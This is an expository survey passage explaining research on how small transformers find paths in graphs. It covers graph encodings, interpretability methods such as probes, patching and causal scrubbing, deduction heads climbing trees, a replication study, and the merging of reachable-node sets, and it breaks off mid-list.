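# How transformers find paths in graphs: edge search, substructure extraction and the evidence for each account

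## Graph tasks, how graphs are written as text, and what can be measured inside a model

Path-finding is the problem of getting from one point in a network to another by following its links. Textbook algorithms solve it in a few lines of code, but researchers also train neural networks on it, mostly transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use this task because a computer can generate unlimited new problems and check every answer, and because a model small enough to analyze in detail can learn it almost perfectly.

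The problem also stands in for harder ones. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, describe it as "a symbolic abstraction of multi-step reasoning". Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, show an exact correspondence between path-finding and proof in one simple kind of logic. Each statement is a point and each rule is a link, so "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" joins two points. A proof that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal, is then a path from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver" through "Alice is warm-blooded". Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, relate the problem to planning, since an agent that chains software calls is also finding a route through a network.

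How a trained transformer computes its answer is less clear. Research groups examining the internals of different models have reported different algorithms, and these findings have come to be labeled edge search and substructure extraction. Comparing the two requires defining some terms.

### Graphs, and three things to ask about them

A directed graph consists of nodes and one-way edges, each running from a source node to a target node. The notation 1→3 stands for an edge from node 1 to node 3. A path is a list of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and its length is the number of edges along it. Node *b* is reachable from node *a* if a path leads from *a* to *b*. A shortest path from *a* to *b* is one with the fewest edges.

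The following graph serves as the example throughout:

```
1 → 2 → 4
1 → 3 → 5 → 6
```

The graph has six nodes and five edges: 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 5→6. The start is node 1 and the goal is node 6. Only one path joins them, so the right node after node 1 is node 3. Node 2 leads only to node 4, which has no outgoing edges.

Two tables of ones and zeros describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix has a 1 in row *i*, column *k* when the edge *i*→*k* exists, so row 1 of the example has ones under 2 and 3. The reachability matrix, in the form Wang and colleagues use, has a 1 in row *t*, column *k* when node *k* can reach node *t*. Row 6 of the example has ones under 1, 3 and 5, and also under 6, because node 6 reaches itself in zero steps.

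Researchers put three kinds of question to a model about a graph. On the example they look like this:

| Task | Question | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next node on a path | start 1, goal 6 | 3 |
| Write a whole path | start 1, goal 6 | 1 3 5 6 |
| Name the nodes of a given shape | A : B , B : C , C : D | 1 3 5 6 |

The third task comes from *From Sequence to Structure* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The question either names a shape ("triangle") or spells it out in letters. The question in the table asks for any four nodes in a chain. The example graph contains only one such chain, which is also the answer to the path task, even though the question gives no start or goal. Dai and colleagues include a path among the nine shapes they test, so the two tasks overlap more than their names suggest.

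Scoring rules also differ, which affects comparisons of accuracy between papers. Kim and He count a next node as correct if it lies on any path to the goal, and Wang and colleagues accept any valid path. Dai, Yang and their co-authors require an exact match with the expected answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, avoid the issue by using only trees, which have a single path from the root to any other node.

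### Writing a graph as text

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, and in these experiments a node label is normally a single token. A graph has no natural order and a row of tokens does, so somebody has to choose a format. An edge list writes out the edges one after another, source first:

`1 2 | 1 3 | 2 4 | 3 5 | 5 6`

An adjacency list takes each node in turn and puts all its out-neighbours behind it:

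`1 : 2 3 , 2 : 4 , 3 : 5 , 5 : 6`

(Nodes 4 and 6 have no outgoing edges to list.) The edge list repeats node 1 for each of its edges, while the adjacency list names it only once as a source. With these separators, the edge list takes 14 tokens and the adjacency list takes 16, but the adjacency list becomes shorter when the nodes with outgoing edges have more than 1.5 such edges on average.

Papers do not always name these formats accurately. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses "adjacency list" for a list of edges. Details of the format can also make the task easier or harder for a model. Brinkmann and colleagues use one token for node 15 as the source of an edge and a different token for node 15 as a target, so their model never has to work out which of the two a label is. They also shuffle the edges to discourage simple rules based on position. After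 a shuffle, 3→5 and 5→6 may be far apart and in either order, so the model has to connect them by the node they share.

### The graph in the prompt and the graph in the weights

In the set-up just described, every input lists a new graph, and the model has to read it. This is the graph in the prompt. The alternative is the graph in the weights. Here one fixed graph underlies all the training data, and no input ever lists it. Wang and colleagues train on sequences that give the source, the target and then a path between them. For the example graph, one such sequence would be

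`1 6 1 3 5 6`

At test time the model receives only `1 6` and has to continue the sequence. It must have stored any information it uses about the edge 3→5 in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Finding a path in a graph given in the prompt is a different problem from finding one in a graph memorised during training, and the same architecture can succeed at one and fail at the other. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a star-shaped graph, in which several equally long chains lead out from a centre. Models trained in the ordinary way failed to learn to find paths in these graphs from the prompt, even when the star was small. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise the edges of one huge star, and it could then produce paths to end points whose full paths it had never seen. They warn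 against applying conclusions from one setting to the other, and note that the literature rarely makes the distinction explicit.

Some experiments fall in between. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, list a small graph in each prompt, but they take all the small graphs from one fixed larger graph, so the same edges recur during training. A model trained this way can answer partly by reading the prompt and partly from memory, and we can't tell from its accuracy alone how much it relies on each.

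### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A table of learned embeddings turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the model combines this with information about the token's position. From then on every position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

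*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*_new = *h*′ + FeedForward(*h*′)

Because layers add to the stream, something that layer 1 writes there can remain available to layer 4.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position, *t*, with the key at every position *u* that it may read:

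weight(*t*, *u*) = softmax over *u* of (query_*t* · key_*u*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position *t*. Attention is useful on graphs because keys and values are separate, so a head can find a position by one property and copy a different property from it. For example, if some position held the whole edge 5→6, a head could match on the 6 and copy the 5.

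The feed-forward layer is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information and feed-forward layers transform it or retrieve stored facts. When the graph is stored in the weights, retrieving facts becomes central.

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, has a causal mask: each position can read only itself and earlier positions. In the edge list above, the final 6 can read the 5 before it, but that 5 cannot read the 6. There is a less obvious consequence. When the prompt gives the graph first and the question afterwards, the model processes the entire edge list without access to the goal, and only the last few positions can bring goal and graph together. The main models of Kim and He are an exception. They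 dropped the mask so that every token could read every other, which means that their results describe a slightly different machine from the one inside a chatbot. (They also trained decoder-only versions, and report the same difficulty in learning larger graphs.)

A transformer's layers run in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. The model appends that token to the text and starts another pass. When each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, a single pass has room for roughly one lookup per layer.

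### Why writing out a path still takes a search

A model that writes a path one node at a time may still need to search, even though each forward pass has to supply only one step. Each new token gets its own pass, so a three-edge path is spread over three passes.

On the example graph, this is true of two passes out of three. After the model writes 3, the only edge from 3 leads to 5, and the only edge from 5 leads to 6, so in each pass it only has to find the edge and copy its far end. At node 1, however, there are two edges, 1→2 and 1→3, and the model can't tell which to follow from these edges alone. Only node 3 leads to the goal, and the model has to work this out within one forward pass, before it writes anything.

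Bachmann and Nagarajan built their star-shaped graph to isolate this point. The centre has many outgoing edges and every node after it has at most one, so only the first node of the answer is hard to predict. They observe that the model could solve the task easily by internally tracing the path back from the goal, which involves no choices, and then writing it in reverse. The same holds for the example graph, where every node except the first has exactly one incoming edge, so writing the path as 6, 5, 3, 1 needs no search. The first token is therefore hard partly because the task requires the path to be written from start to goal.

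How far ahead the model must look varies from graph to graph, and Kim and He have a measure for it, which they call the lookahead. Let *P* be the path from start to goal, and let the *S*ᵢ be paths from the start that share no other node with *P*. Then

*L* = min( |*P*| , maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ| )

In the example, *P* has three edges and the longest wrong branch, 1→2→4, has two, so the lookahead is 2. The definition uses the minimum because a search can succeed either by reaching the goal or by exhausting every wrong branch and taking the one that remains. Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so training on them provides very few hard cases.

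A model that is allowed to write down abandoned branches as well as the final path can do part of the search in the text instead of in the forward pass. Kim and He also trained models of this kind. But the standard tasks allow only the answer, and those are the tasks researchers have used to study what happens inside the model.

### What each measuring method can show

A linear probe is the easiest way to check a claim that a model, after reading the example graph, stores the edge 5→6 at the position of the token 6. The researcher records the vector at that position for thousands of different graphs and trains a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, to predict the source node from the vector. High accuracy on new graphs means that the information is present, but the method is correlational and does not show whether any later layer uses that information. Barez and colleagues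 add that low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a simple classifier misses.

Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation by copying one internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another input with a different answer. For example, the first run could use the example graph with goal 6 (answer 3), and the second the same graph with goal 4 (answer 2). If the output shifts from 2 towards 3, the vector carries information the model uses to tell the two inputs apart. Brinkmann and colleagues measure the shift as a difference between logits, here Logit(3) − Logit(2). A null result is harder to interpret, because transformers often hold the same information in more than one place.

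Causal scrubbing also intervenes, but it reverses the expectation. It starts from a hypothesis about what a component represents, for instance that a certain attention head writes "the node just before the goal". The researcher then replaces the head's output with its output on another graph in which that node is the same and much else is different. If the hypothesis is right, performance should survive. The usual score is the share of performance that the swap leaves intact:

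(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

The L terms are the losses (measures of error) of the model after the swap, of uniform guessing, and of the untouched model. A score of 1 means the swap did not increase the loss, and 0 means the model does no better than uniform guessing. This test gives stronger evidence than patching because it checks what a component represents as well as whether it matters.

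Researchers train a transcoder to stand in for a feed-forward layer by reproducing the layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. They hope that each feature will then have a readable meaning. In circuit tracing, they replace every feed-forward layer with a transcoder and trace which features contributed to a given output. This attributes the output to features without intervening on the original model, so patching would still have to confirm any mechanism it suggests.

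Barez and colleagues list further cautions about cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. In a test on an 18-layer language model, substituting them outright preserved the model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. The tracing procedure corrects for such errors on the prompt under study, but it also holds the attention pattern fixed, which is a problem for graph tasks in particular. If a model finds paths by looking up edges in the prompt, the lookup happens in the attention weights, which the trace does not explain.

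### Where the two labels come from

In September 2025, Dai, Lo and their co-authors described two accounts of path reasoning in transformers. One explains it as a search for relevant edges, for which they cited *ALPINE* and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The other holds that transformers extract substructures from the input, for which they cited *From Sequence to Structure*, which shares three authors with their own paper. They said it was unclear whether any single framework covered both.

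The first label covers different mechanisms. In *ALPINE*, the models store the graph in their weights and look it up. Kim and He put a new graph in every prompt, and their models merge sets of reachable nodes. The wording has also changed. The introduction to the September paper attributes path reasoning to "edge memorization", citing only *ALPINE*. Two months earlier, Dai, Yang and colleagues had described transformers in both studies as finding paths by merging candidate paths drawn from the edge list they receive. That description fits Kim and He's models but not those in *ALPINE*, which receive no edge list.

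The two labels also rest on different tasks, since the edge-search accounts come from models that learned to produce paths and the substructure account comes from models that learned to name shapes. Both accounts could be right, because a network could chain edges to find a route and assemble shapes to find a triangle. Dai, Lo and their co-authors expected the tasks to share a mechanism because both require the same basic grasp of structure, and they proposed a combination of token merging and structural memorisation. Their expectation is reasonable, but it was a starting assumption that the studies they cite had not tested.

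## Following edges back from the goal, one layer at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues give the most detailed account of a transformer chaining edges. They trained a decoder-only model of about 1.2 million parameters, with six layers and one attention head per layer, on 150,000 binary trees (no node has more than two children) of 16 nodes each. The prompt listed a tree's 15 edges, then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal. On 15,000 new trees, it got 99.7% of the paths fully correct. Memorization can't explain that score, because the training set contained only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

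The example graph is itself a binary tree with root 1, and node 6 is one of its leaves, so the algorithm these researchers recovered runs on it directly. In their format, where an arrow marks the separate tokens for target nodes, the prompt would be

`5 →6 , 3 →5 , 2 →4 , 1 →3 , 1 →2 | 6 : 1`

A backward-ordered list runs from the edges nearest the leaves to those nearest the root. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edges but analysed it only on lists in this order.

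### The first layer binds edges and copies the goal

Before layer 1, the position of →6 holds only its own label. The head in layer 1 then performs edge binding: it attends from each target node to the token just before it, which is the source node, and copies that node into the target's position. Afterwards the position of →6 holds both 5 and 6, and the position of →5 holds both 3 and 5. Ma and Sojoudi use the same kind of first layer in a formal construction.

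The same head also copies the goal, 6, into the last position. It can do both jobs because its attention depends on a token's position, not on which node the token names. Brinkmann and colleagues inferred this from the weights, which make the positions of target nodes attend to the position immediately before them, and positions after the goal attend to the goal's position. This rule relies on a fixed prompt layout.

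To check both kinds of copying, they trained linear probes before and after the layer. The F1 score combines the fraction of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Fact to predict | Position probed | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge | its source node | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The edge | its target node | 0.11 | 1.00 |
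| The goal | positions in the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The low score at the source node is expected, because the causal mask allows the model to bind an edge only at its target, the later of the two tokens.

Causal evidence for the copying of the goal also comes from a hackathon project by two of the same researchers. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) ran a similar six-layer model on one tree with two different goals and swapped the vector at the goal's position between the runs. Swapping it before the first layer had a large effect on the output. Swapping it after that layer had little effect, because the first head had already copied the goal to the positions that use it.

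### Deduction heads climb the tree

From layer 2 onwards, the last position holds a node, and the attention head finds the edge that ends at that node and copies its source. Brinkmann and colleagues call a head that does this a deduction head. On the example, the last position collects these nodes:

| Layer | Edge found | Node copied to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (the head copies the goal) | 6 |
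| 2 | 5→6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3→5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1→3 | 1 |

After layer 4 the chain has reached node 1, where the path starts, and the node copied just before that, 3, is the correct output. The chain never reaches node 2, because it follows incoming edges backward and each node in a tree has at most one.

The model then appends 3 to the text and starts a new pass. At the new last position, it climbs again from 6 to 5 to 3, and this time outputs 5. So the model repeats the search for every node it writes, even though the first pass already found the whole path.

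Deduction heads resemble induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. An induction head maps A B … A to B, while a deduction head maps A B … B to A. Both need an earlier layer that copies each token into the position after it. For the edge 5 → 6, that layer puts a copy of 5 at the position holding 6. An induction head at a later 5 would match the copied 5 and return 6, while a deduction head at a later 6 matches the 6 and returns the copied 5.

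(In an appendix, Brinkmann and colleagues attribute deduction heads to K-composition, which means that a head's keys read what an earlier head wrote. Their formula for layer 2 has the query reading the output of layer 1 and the key reading the plain token, so the label looks like a slip. None of the experiments depend on it.)

How the climb stops is less clear. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the goal is only four edges below the root, the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head, but they did not identify the circuit that switches it off. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that positions that had finished climbing began to attend to themselves. They suggested, but did not test, that the feed-forward layers check whether the chain is complete.

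### Swapping one climb for another

The account predicts that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, the head in layer 3 should write node 3, which is two edges above node 6. Its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where node 3 is two edges above the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by causal scrubbing, making such swaps for the head in each layer. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, which is the strongest evidence in the study. The mechanism can climb at most five edges because a model with L layers uses one to bind edges and copy the goal, leaving L − 1 for climbing.

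On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed the test, but the heads in layers 5 and 6 did not. After the swap, the model made confident wrong predictions. When the goal is far away, these two heads must therefore do something other than climb.

The researchers also trained a linear map to predict the next node from the vectors after each layer, to see the best guess available at that stage. They drew the guesses on four trees, with paths of 5 to 13 edges. The drawings show the climb, but four examples are too few to establish the mechanism.

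### Paths longer than the model is deep

A tree with 16 nodes can have a path of 15 edges, three times what deduction heads at the last position can cover. The model handles longer paths by also climbing at positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as commas or source nodes that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. In the first layer, a register token picks up a node of the tree as its subgoal, and the following layers climb from there as they do at the last position. In the final layers, the last position reads the register tokens and joins their stretches of path to its own, a step called path merging.

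The example graph is too small to need this. Suppose instead that a path of nine edges runs in alphabetical order from node a to the goal, j. After four layers the last position holds j, i, h and g. If one register started at g, it now holds g, f, e and d, and if another started at d, it holds d, c, b and a. The stretches share the nodes g and d, so two joins in layers 5 and 6 would complete the path.

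The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the choice of subgoals can't depend on the goal. In a sample of 1,000 trees, Brinkmann and colleagues found that each register usually attended to the same node label regardless of the tree. The register at position 36, for instance, mostly attended to node 6, but switched to another node if node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. This preference comes from the weights, which give each of these positions a learned match with the label of a particular node.

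Since the labels are random, the subgoals are effectively random nodes in the tree, but they can still be useful. A path of ten edges contains 11 of the 16 nodes, so most subgoals lie on it, and climbing from any other node eventually reaches the path.

A position can climb the tree only along edges listed before it, so the order of the edges determines which positions can help trace the path. In backward order, the edges nearest the root come last, so only positions late in the list can read most of the tree. The registers in the published examples are all at position 36 or later in a list of about 44 tokens. In other orders, the positions of the edges themselves can also help. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the position of one target node attend to the edge above its own, and in the next layer to an edge further up. They point out that this cannot happen if every edge precedes the edge above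 it. Saparov and colleagues report a broader version in their models, with merging at every node.

Two experiments support the account of registers. In the first, the researchers used the attention patterns to infer which stretch of path each register should hold, then trained a probe to recover that stretch from the register's vector after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 of 92.82%. This confirms that the vector still contains the copied nodes, although the expected answers came from the same attention patterns that suggested the account.

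In a second, causal experiment, the researchers replaced the vectors at the register positions after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. Over ten runs of 1,000 samples each, they measured how far this moved the output away from the correct child at a node with two children. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a significant effect beyond that. So the model uses the registers when, and only when, the climb at the last position falls short. However, the registers did not account for the whole prediction on long paths, and the experiment does not show how the joining works. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025), which later repeated the work, still lists this mechanism as not fully understood.

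Other studies have found that small transformers are not limited to one step per layer. In *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024), a four-layer model completed four steps of reasoning by doing two of them in parallel in its second layer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the number of steps that L layers can cover, if every position works in parallel, between the order of 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1). For six layers, those expressions equal 32 and 243. With a few registers and some late joins, the tree model uses only a modest part of that capacity.

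### Guessing when the climb falls short

On long paths, the last two layers also apply a simpler rule, which is to move to a child of the current node, preferably one that is not a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a one-step lookahead, which is unrelated to the lookahead used to measure how hard a graph is.

The rule works through the output scores. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target, and each node already on the path loses some score as well. Suppose the model is at node 1 of the example and each contribution counts as one point. The heads attend to 2→4, 3→5 and 5→6, with this result:

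| Node | Points as a source | Points as a target | Points for being on the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The two children of node 1 tie for the highest total because neither is a leaf. The rule does not use the goal, so it cannot distinguish between them. If node 4 did not exist, node 2 would be a leaf with a total of 0, and the rule would correctly rank node 3 first.

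This second case is common on the paths where the model needs help. A path of 13 edges uses 14 nodes and leaves only two for side branches, so a wrong turn usually leads directly to a leaf. The rule would work poorly in large trees with many branches.

Probes show when the necessary information becomes available. A probe for the current node's children, reading the vector at that node's position, scored an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. A probe for whether the children were leaves scored 49.71% after layer 5 and 95.76% after layer 6. This timing is consistent with the failure of the last two heads in the scrubbing test on long paths.

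Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated that test, but left intact whatever the last two heads read from target nodes and registers. The model kept most of its performance on paths of every length, which shows that little else in those two heads matters. The result is weaker support for the lookahead rule, because the researchers did not swap the relevant signals and so did not test what those signals represent.

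*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives related evidence that a tidy account of a circuit can be incomplete. It studies a task in which a model must chain two lookups. The trained five-layer models contained all the expected parts: a head that copies the previous token, two matching heads in sequence, and a step that reads out the answer. In one model, an automated search also found three helper components that belong to no standard account. The isolated circuit scored about 0.92 with the helpers and about 0.59 without them.

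### A replication with cleaner data

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the code and trees that Brinkmann and colleagues had released. They dropped the separate tokens for source and target nodes, since a model can tell the two apart by their order in the pair. They also changed the scoring, counting a path as correct only if every node was right. Brinkmann and colleagues describe their 99.7% as an exact match of complete paths, but according to Maltoni and Ferrara, the released code scored each token separately, which is more lenient.

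The third change corrected a flaw in the training data. The program that generated the trees first laid down the path to the goal, then attached the remaining nodes in the order of their labels. As a result, a child had a higher label than its parent whenever the parent was off the path. Any edge from a higher label to a lower one therefore started on the path, so a model could identify some nodes on the path without following any edges. In a version of the task where models only had to decide whether the goal was reachable, accuracy was 80–90% on the flawed data and 50–60% after Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw.

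After all three changes, the new model still learned to write paths, reaching 99.9% accuracy in about 50 rounds of training with the same number of layers and heads. This rules out the special tokens, the lenient scoring and the flawed data as explanations for the original result. Maltoni and Ferrara say their experiments also confirmed the original findings about the mechanism. But they inspected attention and decoded internal vectors without intervening in the model, so the causal evidence still comes from the original study.

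They also trained a model with only two layers and no feed-forward parts. It reached 54% when writing paths from root to leaf, and 99.7% after only two rounds of training when writing them from leaf to root. The account predicts this difference. Two layers are enough to bind the edges and look up one parent, which is all the model needs for each new node when it starts from the leaf. When it starts from the root, it must trace the whole path up from the leaf before it can choose the first step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer model can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out the steps.

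After one round of training, the six-layer model predicted nodes near the goal much better than nodes near the root, and it could solve only some of the shortest paths. When one step is left, the model only has to copy the goal, and each step further back adds another lookup. Training on whole paths therefore gives a model easy cases that it can build on to follow longer chains of edges back from the goal.

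### Other kinds of graph

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed those easy cases. They trained a separate model for each size of star graph and asked only for the first node after the centre, so that every training example required the same number of steps. Their edges had no direction, and each node in the middle of a branch touches two of them, so a model tracing back from the goal must avoid returning the way it came.

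Their main model had eight layers with one head each. It learned to solve stars with up to five branches of three edges each, but failed on every star with four-edge branches. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed on four-edge branches. Eight layers are more than enough to follow four edges back from the goal, so the difficulty seems to be in learning the procedure rather than carrying it out.

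To see which procedure the successful models had learned, Xu and colleagues measured the share of the last position's attention to edges that fell on the path between goal and centre. If a model spreads its attention evenly over k branches, this share is 1/k. In the failed models it was close to 1/k, for example 0.25 with four branches. With two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a model can check one branch and infer the answer by elimination. Where training succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k, and in the clearest cases the attention moved from the goal in early layers towards the centre in later ones. This movement from goal to centre resembles the climb in trees, but attention alone does not show that the model depends on it.

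In a general directed graph, several edges can end at the same node, so a deduction head may find more than one match. Softmax would then divide the attention between the matches, and the head would copy a mixture of their sources. If the example graph had an extra edge 4→6, the second layer would fetch both 5 and 4, and the third would have to continue from both. The model would then be searching over a growing set of nodes instead of following a single path back from the goal.

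In this line of work, only the hackathon project by Sheshadri and colleagues examined this case directly. They trained a second model, with six layers and four heads per layer, on graphs in which every node can reach every other. Some heads in its first three layers behaved much as in the tree model: one copied the goal, the next attended to edges one step before it, and the next to edges two steps before it. Other heads, which had no counterpart in the tree model, meant that an edge's position could attend to the edges that followed it in the graph as well as to those that led into it.

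## Merging sets of reachable nodes at every position

A transformer that stores sets of nodes, instead of one node at a time, can search graphs in which several edges end at the same node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues report that small trained models do this for every node simultaneously. Each node's vector holds a set of reachable nodes, and each layer merges these sets, so the search can cover up to twice as many steps with each layer.

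They used directed graphs without cycles. The prompt lists the edges in random order and then gives the start and the goal, and the model outputs only the next node. In their format, the example graph could read

`E 3 5 E 1 2 E 5 6 E 2 4 E 1 3 Q 1 6 P 1`

where E marks an edge, Q the question and P the beginning of the path. The correct output is 3.

### Which training graphs teach a model to search

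The lookahead, which measures how far ahead a model must search, is 2 for this question. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, restate it as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed until only one first step can be right. Breadth-first search visits all the nodes one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. In the example, the second round reaches node 4, a dead end, so node 3 must be the answer. Path length alone would overstate the difficulty of some graphs. On a long chain without branches, the start has only one child, so the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is.

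Kim and He generated training graphs in three ways. Their naïve method lines up the nodes and gives each one between one and four parents, chosen at random from the nodes before it. It then shuffles the labels and picks a start and a goal. In graphs of 41 nodes made this way, lookaheads above 6 are extremely rare.

The star method produces star-shaped graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's, but the number of chains and their length vary from graph to graph.

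The balanced method starts with a chosen lookahead, *L*. It builds a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal, then adds wrong branches of *L* or *L* + 1 edges. A model could still use simple rules to exploit the shape of this graph, because the start is the only node with no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. The method therefore adds a chain leading into the start, where there is room, and further nodes with up to three parents and three children each. During training, every lookahead from 1 to 20 is equally common. Twenty is the maximum for 41 nodes, since two branches of 20 edges and their shared start fill the graph.

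The researchers trained a six-layer model on 883 million examples of each kind, and a fourth model on balanced graphs with lookaheads of 12 or less. These are their accuracies on new graphs:

| Trained on | Naïve graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
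| Star | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The scores of the model trained on naïve graphs drop sharply at a lookahead of 5, which was too rare in the training data for the model to learn. They then rise to about one half, probably because guessing succeeds more often. From a lookahead of 14 upwards, a 41-node graph has room for only two full branches, so a guess is right about half the time.

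The model trained on stars answers most balanced questions correctly but only 65% of the naïve ones. Paths in a star never meet, so the model never trained on a node with several parents, which may explain the gap. Only the full balanced set produced a model that scored at least 0.96 on every test.

Frydenlund (2025) suggests in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that balanced graphs block shortcuts and may also contain smaller versions of the search problem, so that a model can learn short searches first and extend them. This fits the results on trees and stars, where models trained on whole paths learned long climbs and models trained on a single distance often failed.

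Training graphs can also be too hard to learn from. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to predict which nodes of a random undirected graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got every pair right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes. The researchers proved that, for a simplified transformer, graphs too deep for the number of layers push training towards a rule based on how many edges each node has, while graphs that are not too deep push it towards a search. When they removed the graphs that were too deep from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm. Training examples therefore have to require a search that the network has enough layers to carry out.

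### How the sets grow

In path merging on the example graph, each node begins with a set that contains only itself. In layer 1, it adds the nodes it can reach along one edge. In each later layer, it adds the sets held by the farthest nodes in its own set.

| Node | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
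| 2 | 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |

Nodes 4 and 6 have no outgoing edges, so their sets still contain only themselves. After layer 2, node 3's set contains the goal (node 6), but node 2's set does not. A later layer can therefore select node 3 over node 2 as the next step.

The table shows one set per node, but in the prompt a node appears at a separate position for each edge it belongs to. Node 3, for instance, appears in both 1→3 and 3→5. An attention head can link two such positions by matching sets that share a node, which Kim and He call token-matching. It can also use position information to find a node one step from its own set.

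If every merge is as large as possible, a set covers 1 step after layer 1, 2 steps after layer 2, 4 after layer 3, and 2^(ℓ−1) after layer ℓ. Six layers could cover 32 steps, whereas the deduction heads in Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer model can climb only five edges at the last position. Ma and Sojoudi later built a transformer by hand in which each added layer also doubles the reach, and Ye and colleagues proved that reach can triple per layer in their simplified model.

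Each node's set can instead hold the nodes that lead to that node. In the example, node 6's set would grow from {6} to {5, 6}, then {3, 5, 6}, then {1, 3, 5, 6}. Node 3 is the only one of node 1's two children in that last set, so it is again the right next step.

To see which direction their models used, Kim and He took 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and counted which nodes on the correct path copied from which. In the model trained on all lookaheads, a node mostly copied from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. This is the doubling pattern, running backward from the goal. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, layers 1 and 4 mostly worked backward, and layers 2 and 3 mostly worked forward. Kim and He suggest that the direction depends on the random starting weights. But the two models also had different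 training data, so either could explain the difference.

### Rebuilding the computation from a trained model

Brinkmann and colleagues tested a hypothesis about what each head does. Kim and He wanted a method that did not require them to know the algorithm in advance. For a given input, they reconstructed which movements of information between positions led to the answer, in these steps:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal vectors, attention weights and output scores.
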